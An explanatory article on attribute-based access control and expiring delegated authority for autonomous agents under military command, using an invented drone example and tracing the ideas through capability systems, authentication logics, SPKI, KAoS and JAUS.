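# Attribute-based access control and time-bound delegated authority for autonomous agents under human commanders

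## Command, delegation and the parts of an access decision

Attribute-based access control is a method of deciding whether a person or machine may do something by checking rules against current facts, such as the requester's rank, the place and the time of day. Time-bound delegated authority is permission that one party gives another and that expires at a set time. Engineers combine the two to govern autonomous agents, which are robots and programs that choose and carry out actions without a human command for each one. Examples include a drone that plans its own route and a program that reads supply reports and reroutes trucks. A language-model agent is an agent that uses a large language model to make its choices. An agent's commander is the human who has authority over its mission and is accountable for its use.

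In an invented example, a major commands an operation that includes a drone, D-7. The major has given a captain the power to order D-7 to fly and take photographs inside area B, a stretch of open ground, from 14:00 to 14:30. D-7 also carries a payload. Only the major may authorise its release, and the major has not delegated that power.

A soldier would follow this without trouble. For software it has to come apart into four questions:

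- Who is asking? A request to take a photograph may come from D-7, or from some other machine using D-7's name.
- Who may grant the authority? The captain may for photographs, and the major alone for the payload.
- What may the agent do with it? Fly and photograph, in area B and nowhere else.
- Do the conditions still hold? D-7 has to be inside area B, and the clock has to read between 14:00 and 14:30, at the moment the camera fires.

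Staff can settle most of this before take-off, but not the conditions, which may be true at 14:05 and false at 14:06. A good deal of the engineering difficulty comes from such changes.

### Command and control

The official American definition, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), treats command and control as a single concept, the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over assigned forces. Writers who separate the two terms define them in slightly different ways. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), describes command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment, and control as the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. *Command and Control Terms of Reference* (2022), by Air Force colonel Frederick Coleman, more bluntly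 defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by time, with command setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control adjusting those conditions as events unfold.

For D-7, the three versions give roughly the same answer. The major exercises command by deciding that D-7 will fly over area B and that nobody else may release the payload. Steering D-7 towards a bridge or turning it back at the edge of area B is control, which software can do. Coleman adds that the people or systems carrying out control often implement a commander's authority without holding it, which describes D-7 well. The captain's position is mixed, since the captain holds a limited share of the major's authority and also directs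 the drone.

Joey Gagnard, a columnist, applies the distinction to military machines in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, arguing that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. His mild example is an order to carry out reconnaissance within a defined area, which is nearly D-7's order. His severe example is an order to find and destroy targets within a defined area, on a battlefield with no civilians present. Both orders consist of an action and a place. That is a decent argument for specifying the permitted action in every grant, and never letting "operate in area B" permit whatever the machine can do there.

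Delegation means letting someone else use one's own authority. Under the U.S. Army manual, commanders decide how much to delegate by judging a subordinate's capability and experience, and they identify the decisions that only they may make. The decision about the payload is one of these. The major remains accountable for the result after delegating, and the captain is accountable to the major for using the delegated authority properly. Nobody can discipline a drone such as D-7, so every permission it holds must be traceable to a person.

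A grant to a drone also leaves less discretion than a grant to an officer. Under Army doctrine, officers who lose contact with their commander should depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. A drone under an access policy cannot do this. At 14:31 D-7 may not take the photograph, even if the major would have wanted it badly. This rigidity is a drawback, but the alternative is hard to check. Richard and colleagues observe that when a commander hands an agent a high-level goal, the limits of what it may do frequently remain ambiguous. If the goal is "Find out what is happening in area B", no program can verify whether a given act falls inside it. "Photograph area B until 14:30" is less flexible, but a program can check whether an act falls within it.

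### Legal authority and the permission state

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in August 2026, starts from the point that commanders and operators have legal authority and an autonomous weapon does not. The weapon instead has a permission state, the set of actions its software will execute without fresh human input. At 14:05, D-7's permission state includes flying and photographing in area B but not releasing the payload.

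D-7's permission state can allow more or less than the major's legal authority does. If the major cancels the flight and the radio message never arrives, D-7 goes on taking photographs that nobody now authorises. If D-7's clock runs forty minutes fast, it refuses a photograph at 14:05 that the captain has every right to order. Allowing too much is usually more dangerous than allowing too little. A technical system cannot create or remove legal authority, so it can only try to keep the permission state within what the responsible humans have authorised.

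Read literally, the captain's order also ends the drone's permission to fly at 14:30, when D-7 may still be in the air. For weapons that lose some of their permissions, Oktenli proposes a floor, a minimum set of permissions that designers fix before the mission. The machine may lose permission to engage but keep permission to navigate, relay data or return to a designated area. D-7 needs a floor too, so suppose it has standing permission to fly home and land, separate from the captain's grant.

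### What the software needs to express

The major, the captain and D-7 are all principals, meaning any person, organisation, program or key that can make a request or grant authority. Authentication is checking that a principal is who it claims to be, and authorisation is deciding whether that principal may do a particular thing. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) stress this distinction in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. It matters here because the captain can prove their identity beyond doubt and still have no authority to release the payload.

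An attribute is a named fact with a value, such as rank = captain, position = area B or time = 14:05. It may describe the requester, the thing requested, the action or the surroundings. A policy is a set of rules over such facts, and attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants or refuses each request by evaluating those rules. *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that decisions can change from one request to the next because an attribute has changed. For example, when D-7 crosses the boundary of area B, its position attribute changes and its next request fails, without anyone editing a rule.

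Whoever turns an order into a policy has to settle questions that the order left open. Hu and colleagues warn that rules in ordinary language may be ambiguous and hard to encode. For example, "Photograph inside area B" could restrict where the drone is or what the picture shows, and a tilted camera over area B can photograph a village well outside it. If the staff decide that the order restricts both, D-7's software has to report where the camera is pointing, which the order did not specify, as well as where the drone is.

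The captain's order also has to reach D-7 in a form that nobody can forge. A digital signature does this with a pair of matched numbers called keys. The captain keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short code from the text of the order. Anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the text, and if somebody changes 14:30 to 14:50, the check fails. A successful check shows that a holder of the captain's private key signed exactly these words, but not that the captain had the power to grant what the order grants.

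An authority token is a signed statement that a named agent may perform stated actions on a named principal's authority. It stops being valid at a stated time, called its expiry. D-7's token expires at 14:30 without anyone having to send a message, though D-7 does need a working clock. To check that the captain could issue the token, the software follows the delegation chain, the sequence of grants linking the token back to the human who first held the authority. Here, the major granted authority to the captain, who granted it to D-7. Each link may pass on the same authority or less, which is called attenuation. The captain could limit D-7 to the northern half of area B until 14:20, but could not extend the flight to 14:45 or add the payload, because the major's grant includes neither.

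### One photograph at 14:05

D-7 is over area B, and its mission software has picked out a bridge to photograph. Between that choice and the picture, the request takes this path:

1. The mission software sends a request with the agent's name, the action, the point where the camera will aim and the captain's token. It needs a key to prove that it is D-7, and it needs the token. It does not need the policy.
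2. The policy enforcement point (PEP), the component that stands in front of the camera, holds the request and passes it on for a decision. It needs to recognise a command that would take a photograph and to know where to send the question. It does not need to know anything about majors and captains.
3. The policy decision point (PDP), the component that evaluates the policy, collects what it needs: the policy itself, the public keys for checking signatures, and the current attributes. Hu and colleagues call a source of attributes a policy information point. D-7 has several, among them its clock, its navigation receiver, the sensor that measures the camera's angle and a list of who holds which post.
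4. The PDP checks that the signatures are good and the chain runs back to the major, that the token covers photography, that the drone and the bridge are both inside area B, and that the time is between 14:00 and 14:30. Everything holds, and it returns "permit".
5. The PEP lets the command through to the camera.

If the mission software sends a request to release the payload, the request takes the same path to a different PEP, in front of the release mechanism. The captain's signature is still genuine, but the PDP finds no grant from the major that covers a release, so it returns "deny" and the mechanism stays shut.

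All of this depends on the PEP being the only path to the camera. If the mission software can trigger the shutter over another connection, the decision point may return correct decisions that have no effect.

The PDP's location also matters. Hu and colleagues allow for a central decision service or separate local ones. A PDP at headquarters can use the newest policy and staff records, but D-7 can reach it only while the radio link works. A PDP on board keeps working during disconnected operation, when the link to commanders and servers is lost or unreliable, but it may rely on old information. Fetching attributes in advance helps with those that change slowly, such as who holds the captain's post, but not with those that change quickly, such as D-7's position.

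When the check cannot be completed, the usual rule is to fail closed, which means refusing the action. Refusing a photograph means a missed picture, but the drone could be lost if it is refused permission to fly home and land. This is another reason to keep that permission out of the captain's grant.

### Why a role list or a shared password falls short

The simplest alternative is a list of names attached to the camera. Somebody decides in advance that the captain belongs on it. The list can't record a time such as 14:30, so the captain stays on it until somebody removes the name. Hu and colleagues point out that such decisions are static, and that people accumulate privileges when nobody revokes them.

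Roles are tidier, because the staff attach permissions to "captain" once and then assign people to the role. But every captain then has the same permissions at every hour. To express the real order, the staff would need a role such as "captain who may photograph area B with D-7 from 14:00 to 14:30". With five drones, ten areas and 48 half-hour slots in a day, photography alone would need 2,400 roles. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". They concede that an organisation can reach the same results with lists or roles, so the objection is practical. It takes a lot of work to show that thousands of narrow roles add up to the intended rule, and it is hard to find every place that needs changing when the rule changes.

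A shared password is worse. It shows only that the sender knows it, so if the captain and the major both use it, D-7 cannot tell which of them is asking for the payload. The password has no area or time limit. Withdrawing it from one person means changing it for everyone, and nobody can establish later who used it.

Attributes make the policy for D-7 short, but somebody has to keep the list of posts current and the reported position accurate. Hu and colleagues write that ABAC "does not work" without adequate attributes.

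### 14:12

Suppose that at 14:12 the major learns that a rescue helicopter is about to enter area B and cancels the flight. Withdrawing authority before it expires is called revocation, and D-7 may be out of radio contact when it happens. Suppose also that jamming has shifted D-7's reported position by two kilometres. Every signature is then genuine, but the context is false. Context means the current facts about the agent, its task and its surroundings on which a permission depends. If a photograph from 14:12 later shows the village outside area B, an investigator will need the audit record, which is the stored evidence of who authorised the action, under which policy and on which facts.

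The jamming may also stop for a few seconds at 14:13 and give D-7 one clean position. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute deals mostly with this situation. He argues that a machine should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and should regain it only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. Otherwise an enemy who can switch the jamming on and off can influence when the machine may act.

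## Weapon locks and the logic of delegation, 1960s to 1990s

The permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon, is an early case of a machine enforcing who may authorise a weapon's use. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the United States to buying such locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way. A memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a single psychotic individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat,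 and making a seized weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the lone individual and would deter the troops, but that making a seized weapon useless needed more development.

The locks needed a code, and Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, down to the American custodian beside the weapon. Choosing who held the code therefore meant choosing who could authorise use. This is crude delegation, and a code alone has the same limits as a shared password. Computer scientists came to the problem of granting narrower authority through their work on protecting files on shared computers.

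### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

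The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write in the directory that held the billing file, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory, and its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Blocking only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare eventually let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, which helped until some programs needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

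Hardy traces the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. A program in this position is a confused deputy. Someone who controls part of its input can get it to use the other party's authority.

D-7 could end up in the same position. Suppose the major's standing permission to fly home and land also lets the drone photograph the runway to check for obstacles. The captain, who has no authority over the airfield, requests a picture at coordinates on the runway. If the PDP checks only whether D-7 may photograph that spot, it will approve the request, and the captain will get a picture on the major's authority. This is why the request at 14:05 had to include the captain's token, which covers only area B, as well as the drone's name.

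Hardy's remedy was the capability, a protected reference that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler keeps a separate capability for the statistics file and has to choose which of the two to use each time it writes. Hardy also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than those built on access lists, though he was senior architect at a company that made a capability system.

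Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) point out in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* that when holders can transfer capabilities, containing their spread is a serious concern, and that the service never checks whether the holder is a reasonable delegate. Their example is a file server that should refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even if an unlucky user has logged on to it. If an enemy copied the captain's token to another drone, a camera that checked only the token would obey that drone, so D-7 needs its own key as well.

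### Says, speaks for and controls

To make decisions that depend on both the delegator and the delegate, engineers needed a precise account of what a delegation means. A group at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation produced one, together with a working system, which Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe. Abadi and colleagues set out the logic more fully a year later. It has three main expressions:

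- **P says s.** The checker may proceed as though principal P had made the statement s. An order counts as a statement too: Lampson and colleagues interpret "read this file" as "it would be a good thing to read this file".
- **A speaks for B.** If A says something, B says it as well. The captain's key speaks for the captain, for instance. People have no direct path into a computer, so every human order reaches it through a key, a keyboard or some other channel that speaks for the person.
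- **P controls s.** If P says s, then s holds. This is jurisdiction: the checker trusts P on this particular statement.

"Speaks for" delegates broad authority. If the major signed "the captain speaks for me", every order from the captain would count as the major's, including one to release the payload. Lampson and colleagues therefore mention a version that applies only to certain statements, such as requests to read or requests about one named file. Abadi and colleagues prefer to limit a delegation with roles, in which a principal deliberately acts with reduced powers. The simplest choice for D-7 is "controls", which is already tied to one statement.

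### Deriving the photograph

Let "photo" stand for the statement that D-7 is to photograph inside area B. The PDP starts from five premises:

1. The captain's key says photo. (The signature on the order checks out.)
2. The captain's key speaks for the captain.
3. The major's key says that the captain controls photo. (This is the major's signed grant.)
4. The major's key speaks for the major.
5. The major controls the statement "the captain controls photo".

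The rest is short:

6. From 1 and 2, the captain says photo.
7. From 3 and 4, the major says that the captain controls photo.
8. From 5 and 7, the captain controls photo.
9. From 6 and 8, photo.

The PDP returns "permit". Premises 1 and 3 arrive as signed messages, and premises 2 and 4 come from a directory of keys that the PDP trusts. Nobody proves premise 5. The staff install it on D-7 before take-off, and legal authority enters the software through it.

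Now suppose the captain signs an order to release the payload. Step 6 still works, and the PDP concludes that the captain says release. Step 8 fails because the major never signed a grant saying that the captain controls release. The captain could sign such a grant instead, but the PDP has no premise giving the captain jurisdiction over who may order a release. The PDP denies the request because it cannot prove that release is authorised, even though it has not proved that release is forbidden.

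If the major had carelessly signed "the captain speaks for me", the same order would succeed. The captain says release, so the major says release, and the major controls release. Every step of this proof is valid, so one overbroad sentence in a grant undoes the restriction.

That example assumes that the major may appoint somebody to speak for the major. Lampson and colleagues adopt a general axiom that any principal can appoint any other to speak for it. Abadi and colleagues do not adopt it, because it goes wrong when the principal is a group. If each captain speaks for the group "captains", the axiom would let any captain add a sergeant to the group. Lampson and colleagues concede in a footnote that the general axiom is too powerful and that it would be better to assume only some instances of it. This more cautious version is better for a chain of command, because it requires somebody to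 write down who may appoint whom, as in premise 5.

The logic of Abadi and colleagues has no timestamps or lifetimes. Lampson and colleagues handle time with an informal rule that a conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise. If the captain's order runs until 14:30 but the certificate for the captain's key expires at 14:20, D-7 has to stop at 14:20. Lampson and colleagues suggest writing "s until t" to build this rule into the logic, but do not develop the idea. Position can be added as another premise, for example that the navigation receiver controls "D-7 is inside area B", but the proof will still go through if the receiver is wrong.

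### The logic in a working system

The Digital group's implementation was the default authentication system for the 50 researchers at its laboratory. A delegation typically lasted about 30 minutes, after which the delegate had to ask for a new one. Lampson and colleagues reported that refreshing one certificate took under 0.001% of a processor's time, on machines that needed 15 milliseconds to check a certificate. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a design that checked credentials by the formal rules of the logic and ran efficiently enough for a substantial community of users.

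Renewal requires the delegator to be reachable. For jobs that had to keep running after a user logged out, Lampson and colleagues proposed a highly available software agent that would renew the user's delegations, but they had not worked out the details. They noted that disconnected operation raised similar issues. The problem is harder for a drone that loses its link behind a hill than for an office computer left on overnight. If D-7 needed a fresh grant every ten minutes, losing the link for eleven minutes would end its flight over area B.

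Abadi and colleagues show that no algorithm can settle every question in the calculus of principals, and that even a fairly general version of the access question takes exponential time. They obtain a practical algorithm by restricting the form of requests and access lists. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which suggests having D-7's mission software gather the certificates and assemble the proof, while a small, trusted PDP only checks it. If the mission software makes a mistake, D-7 may be denied a photograph it was entitled to, but the PDP will not accept a bad proof.

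Lampson and colleagues also propose writing the proof into the audit trail, where it gives a complete account of what access the system granted and why. For the 14:05 photograph, that account would be the nine lines above.

### Certificates that a machine can combine

By the end of the 1990s, engineers had turned such statements into standard data formats. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes an experimental design in which a certificate is reduced to five fields: the issuer's key, the subject's key, a true-or-false value for whether the subject may delegate further, the authorisation, and the dates and times between which it is valid.

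A checker can merge two certificates into one if the subject of the first is the issuer of the second, the first allows delegation, and the authorisations and times overlap. Suppose that the captain's certificate for D-7 contains two mistakes, a payload release and a late finish:

| Field | Major to captain | Captain to D-7 | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Major's key | Captain's key | Major's key |
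| Subject | Captain's key | D-7's key | D-7's key |
| May delegate | True | False | False |
| Authorisation | Fly, photograph | Photograph, release payload | Photograph |
| Valid | 14:00 to 14:30 | 14:05 to 14:50 | 14:05 to 14:30 |

The combined certificate keeps only the actions on both lists, the later start time and the earlier end time. Attenuation is therefore automatic, even if nobody notices that the captain overreached. The captain may not find out until the release mechanism stays shut. Areas are harder to combine than times. The standard rule can narrow "area B" to "area B, northern half" if the second is the first with an item added, but comparing two arbitrary shapes on a map would need special software.

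The chain starts with an unsigned entry in the checker's own memory, which gives authority to a first key and serves the same purpose as premise 5. Ellison illustrates the benefit with a firewall protecting Defense Department computers. An access list for the whole department would be huge, and it would need further lists of who may edit it, since an Army officer should not decide on access for the Navy. With certificates, the firewall stores one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, they delegate to theirs, and eventually an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to delegate that permission. Because it stores so little, the firewall could be a sealed device that fits in one hand. A small drone also benefits from needing to store only one entry.

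The designers disagreed about how to control re-delegation. One camp wanted no control, because people forbidden to delegate can still lend out their private keys or sign requests on someone else's behalf, and a ban might encourage them to do so. Another wanted a numeric limit, so that an issuer could allow two further links, for example. The group rejected the number because issuers can't predict how many links they will need (a temporary key for a laptop already adds one) and because a limit on depth doesn't restrict how many delegates each person appoints. They settled on a true-or-false setting, and assumed that most people would guard their keys or keep them in hardware that prevents copying. Because the table sets this control to "false", no certificate that D-7 signs for another drone will count. D-7 could still relay that drone's requests as its own if its software allowed it.

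SPKI also attaches authority directly to keys. The access decision doesn't depend on whose name goes with a key, though investigators can look up the name later if something goes wrong. A corrupt directory of names therefore can no longer produce a false permit. But a commander is accountable by name, so a military user would still have to maintain that directory carefully. Ellison allows for online validity checks but notes that issuing short-lived certificates can take fewer signatures and less network traffic, an approach later used for tokens.

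*The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999), published in the same month, specifies a system that puts more of the decision into conditions. KeyNote's basic unit is the assertion, a small structured program that describes which actions the holders of particular keys may perform. Local policies and signed credentials use the same language. The application describes the requested action as a set of attributes, and the assertions test them. For D-7, one condition might require that the action is "photograph", the area is "B" and the time is before 14:30. Expiry is then one of several tests on the request's attributes.

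### From office computers to military operations

Shiu-Kai Chin, Susan Older and colleagues later applied this kind of logic to military concepts of operations, which describe who gives which orders to whom during a mission. In the major's operation, one proof would cover the captain acting on the major's order and another D-7 acting on the captain's. To write the proofs, the staff must state every grant of jurisdiction that the plan depends on. If the plan expects D-7 to obey the captain about the payload but nobody has granted the captain that jurisdiction, the staff will find the missing grant before the flight.

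A manual by Chin (2026) documents the current form of the work. It embeds the logic from Chin and Older's 2011 textbook in HOL-4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proves there that the logic's inference rules are sound, meaning they never lead from true statements to a false one. A single unsound rule could produce false permits in every system that used it.

Such a proof does not establish its own premises. The analyst has to assume that each key speaks for the right officer, that the officer still holds the post, and that the statements of jurisdiction match the authority that the law and the commander gave. In D-7's case these are premises 2, 4 and 5. HOL-4 would accept a proof built on the major's careless "the captain speaks for me" as readily as one built on the narrower grant.

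## First agents and robots under military command, 2000 to 2010

The systems of the 1990s mostly controlled access to files and networks. Over the next decade, engineers tried two different ways of controlling agents and robots. KAoS is a set of software services that check the actions an agent attempts against written policies. JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, is a messaging standard for robots, and one of its services determines which console is in control by comparing two numbers.

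### Four kinds of policy

The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed KAoS with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, describe the version of 2003, which had four types of policy. For D-7 they might look like this:

- **Positive authorisation** permits an action: D-7 may photograph inside area B.
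- **Negative authorisation** forbids one: D-7 may not send pictures unencrypted.
- **Positive obligation** requires one: D-7 must report its position every five minutes.
- **Negative obligation** waives a requirement: D-7 need not report during radio silence.

The access logics of the 1990s dealt only with permission, so a drone that never took off would break no rule about what it may photograph. Commanders also need to impose obligations, because most orders tell a subordinate to do something.

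KAoS policies apply to domains, which are groups of people and agents. A domain can be a headquarters, a nation's forces or a team that exists for one afternoon. Domains can be nested, and an agent can belong to several if policy allows. Administrators either list the members by name or define them by a shared property, such as being in a particular place. D-7, for example, could join a domain called "aircraft over area B" by flying into that area. Defining members this way comes close to ABAC, which standards committees were developing in the same years.

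KAoS stores its policies in DAML, a language for writing definitions that software can reason about. The basic vocabulary arranges 79 classes, such as actors, actions and places, in a hierarchy, so if somebody forbids "communication", the software can infer that the ban covers sending a photograph. Administrators can build policies from menus in a graphical tool without having to read DAML.

### When two policies collide

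KAoS can detect three kinds of conflict between policies: an action is both permitted and forbidden, both required and waived, or both required and forbidden. A theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions from stated facts, checks whether the actions covered by two policies can overlap. If they can, KAoS keeps the policy with higher precedence and narrows the other as little as possible.

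Suppose there is a second drone, D-8. An old policy permits both drones to photograph and to transmit in both halves of area B. A new policy with higher precedence forbids D-7 to photograph in the northern half. The old policy covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of drone, action and place, and only one of them has to go. KAoS takes the drones, the actions and the places in turn, and replaces the old policy with three smaller ones:

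1. D-8 may photograph and transmit in both halves.
2. D-7 may transmit in both halves.
3. D-7 may photograph in the southern half.

These cover 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 combinations. KAoS also keeps a pointer to the original policy, so it can restore the missing combination if somebody lifts the ban.

The method for deciding precedence is much cruder. The 2003 version favours policies with larger priority numbers and later update times. Suppose the major bans photography at 14:12, and the captain, who hasn't heard, permits it again at 14:13 with the same priority number. If KAoS lets the captain edit policies, the captain's newer policy takes precedence. Uszok and colleagues note that a policy without a priority number may inherit one from the person who defined it, which would let rank affect precedence. They planned to add precedence based on the relative authority of the people who imposed the policies.

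Finding and resolving conflicts took a fraction of a second on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III. Loading each new policy into the theorem prover typically took about ten times as long, for reasons the developers did not yet understand. That delay matters most when a commander changes the rules during a mission.

### Enforcement without the agent's cooperation

Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, distinguish policies from norms, which agents may learn or adopt themselves and which designers back up with incentives and sanctions. A KAoS policy binds an agent even if the agent has not consented to it or does not know it exists. Where possible, KAoS blocks forbidden actions in advance instead of punishing them later. This seems the right choice for agents that may be buggy or malicious, because such agents may not follow rules.

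A component called the domain manager sends approved policies to guards, each of which manages one computing environment, such as the computer on board D-7. The guard installs enforcers, and each enforcer intercepts particular types of action. An enforcer can be both PEP and PDP, checking each attempted action against policies stored locally.

The strength of enforcement depends on where it is built in. Enforcement in the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, can cover any agent running there, however its developer wrote it. Another method requires the developer to change one reference in the agent's code, and agents without the change typically get very few permissions. Programmers also have to write an enforcer for each type of action. The policy menu lists only actions that have an enforcer, so staff cannot issue a ban that nothing enforces.

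Obligations are harder to enforce than authorisations because software cannot block an omission. If D-7 fails to report its position, software can only detect the missing report, then try to fix the cause or reduce D-7's permissions. In 2003, KAoS could represent obligations and resolve conflicts between them, but it could enforce only authorisations.

KAoS handles missing facts cautiously. If D-7's position is unknown, KAoS treats a ban on photographing in some area as applying, and a permission to photograph in area B as not applying. But each domain also has a default for actions that no policy covers, and that default can be "permit". If D-7's position were lost in such a domain, the captain's permission would no longer apply, no other policy would cover the photograph, and the default would allow it. D-7's domain fails closed only if it forbids everything the staff have not explicitly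 permitted.

Enforcers can keep working from their stored policies when the link to the central directory fails. Uszok and colleagues write that, at worst, enforcers temporarily can't be notified of changes. For the major at 14:12, the change is the cancellation, so enforcers could keep applying the cancelled policy. An expiry time would limit how long they could do so, but the sample policy includes a time of last update and no expiry time. Uszok and colleagues list better handling of time as future work.

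### A coalition in an invented war

KAoS had its military trial in the Coalition Agents Experiment, which ran from February 2000 to October 2002 with 26 formal partners from Britain, the United States and Australia. *The coalition agents experiment*, by Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, describes its three demonstrations, which are set in 2012 in Binni, a fictional territory on the Sudanese Plain. In the scenario, a country called Gao has annexed Binni, and another called Agadez is attacking it. A United Nations coalition, which at first includes Gao, tries to keep the two countries apart.

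The agents were programs that gathered, translated and passed on information for the various headquarters. Their domains followed the human organisation of national chains of command, shared headquarters and functional groups such as intelligence. *Coalition Agents Experiment*, an earlier article by Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, gives two examples of policies: agents in the air headquarters must encrypt all messages to one another, and no agent may belong to both the American and the British domain. Such policies limit what an agent does without telling it how to do its job, and the article compares them to stop signs and highway patrols rather than to a route planner.

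In the 2000 demonstration, Gao fed the coalition false information and later launched a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with work until it can do nothing else. KAoS and its companion system Nomads, which limits an agent's use of processing and network capacity, detected and stopped the attack. A year later, the planners had to rearrange a bombing mission at an hour's notice to spare animals in a safari park, and agents carried the animals' positions and the changed plans between systems.

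The final demonstration, before more than a hundred officials in Rhode Island, had the most to do with delegated permission. After submarines damaged an Australian ship, administrators changed the policies on where agents could run so that medical monitoring programs could move to the ship's computers. A new partner, Arabello, then offered data from its underwater sensors, under a policy that let its agents report only on Agadez submarines and only to coalition agents. Australia wanted to help Arabello without revealing how good its own magnetic sensor was, so its policy lowered the resolution of the images before Arabello received them. Lowering the resolution is a useful third option besides permitting or denying access, since the captain might want an ally to see D-7's photographs, but not at full sharpness.

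The experiment provides only thin evidence. The demonstrations followed storyboards, and Allsopp and colleagues support their claim of good progress with examples from those storyboards. They say that the agents added no noticeable load on computers or networks, but give no figure. In one example, a fictional casualty reaches treatment 30 minutes earlier because the agents replan a helicopter flight. The paper reports no comparison with a headquarters using ordinary software, and no count of actions that KAoS wrongly allowed or blocked. The policies governed messages, computing resources and the movement of programs between computers, so the experiment did not show whether they would work on robots.

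### Two people and five robots on a pier

Some years later the Florida institute tried KAoS on real robots. *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, reports an outdoor exercise in which two people and five robots of different kinds had to find and apprehend an intruder on a cluttered Navy pier. The people gave orders in ordinary language. A robot could search on its own, or a person could drive it directly.

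During the exercise, a commander responsible for the whole team created two smaller teams and appointed a leader for each. Roles such as "leader" carried a set of permissions and obligations, and agents could join or leave a team as the structure changed. The policies that the researchers tried included ones to enforce the chain of command, make robots acknowledge requests, and notify the right teammates of a problem. KAoS could also keep robots out of a restricted area or require them to ask permission before certain actions.

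Johnson and colleagues were most interested in policies that cut across several parts of the system. For example, somebody steering a robot needs a higher video frame rate than somebody watching the same camera, so the right use of the network depends on each person's current role. Similarly, if a robot moved out of radio range, the network software could require another robot to drive to a spot where it could relay the signal, provided the second robot was authorised to do so. A commander who thinks of movement permissions and network settings as separate could be surprised to see a robot leave its post to repair a radio link.

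The institute had also built a component called Kaa for adjustable autonomy, which means changing during a mission how much a machine may or must do without a human. Kaa monitors the team, compares the benefits and drawbacks of the feasible options, and picks the best. If a robot's camera fails while it is obliged to watch for movement, Kaa could switch the robot to sonar, hand the duty to another robot or suspend the duty. It can change authorisations as well as obligations, with or without human involvement, so long as the change is consistent with policy. The major's exclusive power over D-7's payload would therefore have to be a policy that Kaa cannot alter, because Kaa might reasonably change a mere setting to make the team more useful.

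Johnson and colleagues argue that rules written into a robot's code are hard for anyone except its developer to understand, let alone change, and the pier exercise reasonably supports writing the rules separately. The exercise offers little evidence on reliability. They do not report how long the search took, how often a policy stopped a robot, or how the team would have done without KAoS.

### One byte of authority

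According to *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, A Set of SAE Interoperability Standards*, the Pentagon's Joint Robotics Program started JAUS in 1998, partly to reduce the number of military robots that could not work with other systems. The engineering society SAE International published the core of JAUS as a standard, *JAUS Core Service Set*, in 2008. One of the standard's seven services, Access Control, manages exclusive control for safety-critical operations.

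OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, a reference page from a company that makes JAUS software, sets out the rules of version 1.1. To request control of a robot, a console sends a one-byte authority code from 0 to 255, where 255 is the highest. If nobody is in control, the robot accepts any request whose code is at least as high as its own default code.

From then on the robot executes commands only from that console. Another console can take over, or pre-empt, only with a strictly higher code, so two captains with equal codes cannot interrupt each other. The console in control must also repeat its request before a timer runs out. OpenJAUS's *ReportTimeout* (2019) gives the timer one byte as well, in seconds, so the longest timeout is four minutes and 15 seconds. Setting it to zero turns the timer off.

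Suppose D-7 has a default code of 50 and a timeout of ten seconds, the captain's console has code 100, and the major's has 200. A console in control repeats its request every five seconds.

| Time | What happens | D-7's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:05:00 | The captain's console requests control with code 100 | Accepts, because 100 is not below 50 |
| 14:12:00 | The major's console requests control with code 200 | Accepts, and notifies the captain's console that it has lost control |
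| 14:12:05 | The captain's console requests control again | Refuses for insufficient authority |
| 14:12:20 | The major's console sends its last request before its radio fails | Accepts and restarts the timer |
| 14:12:30 | The timer runs out | Releases control, leaving nobody in charge |
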